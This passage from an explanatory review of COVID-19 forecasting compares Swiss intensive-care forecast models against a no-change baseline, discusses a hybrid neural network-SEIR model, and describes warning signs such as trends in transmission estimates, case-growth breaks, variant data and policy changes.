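|---|---|---|---|---|
| CZ | 7% | 14% | 2 of 17 | 2 of 26 |
| BT | 6% | 10% | 3 of 17 | 11 of 26 |
| MG | 12% | 19% | All but two of 43 at both horizons | |
| No change | 6% | 9% | | |

None of the models was more accurate than assuming no change. The intervals were more misleading than the central forecasts. CZ's intervals were only three patients wide on average, for both three-day and seven-day forecasts. For 7 December, CZ's range was 184 to 187 patients and BT's was 188 to 270, so at least one had to be wrong. The website had no guidance on which model to trust.

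Petermann and colleagues rightly blame the narrow intervals partly on the deterministic equations. Their broader argument is weaker. They say differential equations are unsuitable for short forecasts because health data arrive daily, but a computer can run the same model in daily steps with almost the same result. They recommend fitting simple curves to about ten days of data and applying expert judgement, but they didn't test this method.

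*A hybrid Neural Network-SEIR model for forecasting intensive care occupancy in Switzerland* (Delli Compagni, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested an SEIR model from the website, extended to include vaccination, over a longer period. From the start of the second wave to mid-January 2021, the model's national forecasts for three days ahead were too high, with a mean error of 78 beds. The mean error fell to 59 beds in the next phase, then rose to 125 beds after the government relaxed restrictions on 14 April, when the forecasts were too low.

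A likely cause of the errors in three-day forecasts is that the model used one transmission level for each phase of about three months and did not correct its curve to match the latest number of patients. When the researchers added a neural network that predicted the model's error, partly from its most recent error, the mean error fell to between 16 and 19 beds in all three phases. A change in transmission after the forecast was made can't explain the errors. Patients in this model reach intensive care an average of 11 days after their symptoms begin, so almost everyone who will be there in three days is already infected.

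### Warning signs at the forecast origin

The most direct warning that a forecast may fail is a trend in the estimates of β, the transmission rate. If they averaged 0.15 over the last seven days and 0.16 over the seven days before, transmission is falling. If β keeps falling at that pace, a two-week forecast of the number infected will be about 20% too high.

A break in the case trend can also give a few days' notice. Zakharov and Balykina (2024), in *Retrospective analysis and forecasting of the spread of viruses in real time*, tracked the daily percentage increase in Moscow's total cases before the Delta wave. This rate fell until 2 June 2021, stayed at 0.24% for three days and reached 0.32% by 8 June, so new cases had risen by about a third in less than a week. Their forecast from 8 June, made in hindsight, was off by 10.4% for new cases over the next six days.

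The same indicator can also mislead by falling while daily new cases rise, which happens when new cases grow more slowly than the total. In St. Petersburg, it fell from 14.9% on 22 April 2020 to 6.05% on 15 May, while new cases rose from 294 to 541 a day.

Forecasters can also find warnings outside the case counts, such as signs that regional trends are diverging, that a holiday is about to disrupt testing, or that a variant's share of sequenced samples is growing. Variant data were hard to use in early 2021. Germany's public health institute reported on 10 February that Alpha's share was rising continuously, but warned that the samples might not be representative. Poland had sequenced only 2,271 samples by the end of March.

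An announced policy change is a clear reason not to keep β fixed, though its effect is hard to predict. Poland tightened its restrictions on 27 March 2021. Two Polish teams had anticipated the change and correctly forecast that cases would soon fall, while most other forecasts showed continued growth. But reported cases peaked in the week ending 3 April, too early for the restrictions to have had much effect on them. The teams had also expected a seasonal decline, and the Easter holiday may have lowered the count.

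Some changes come without warning. A forecaster can't detect a variant that nobody has sequenced or know how strictly people will follow a new rule. Reporting delays also hide changes in transmission during the last few days before the forecast origin.
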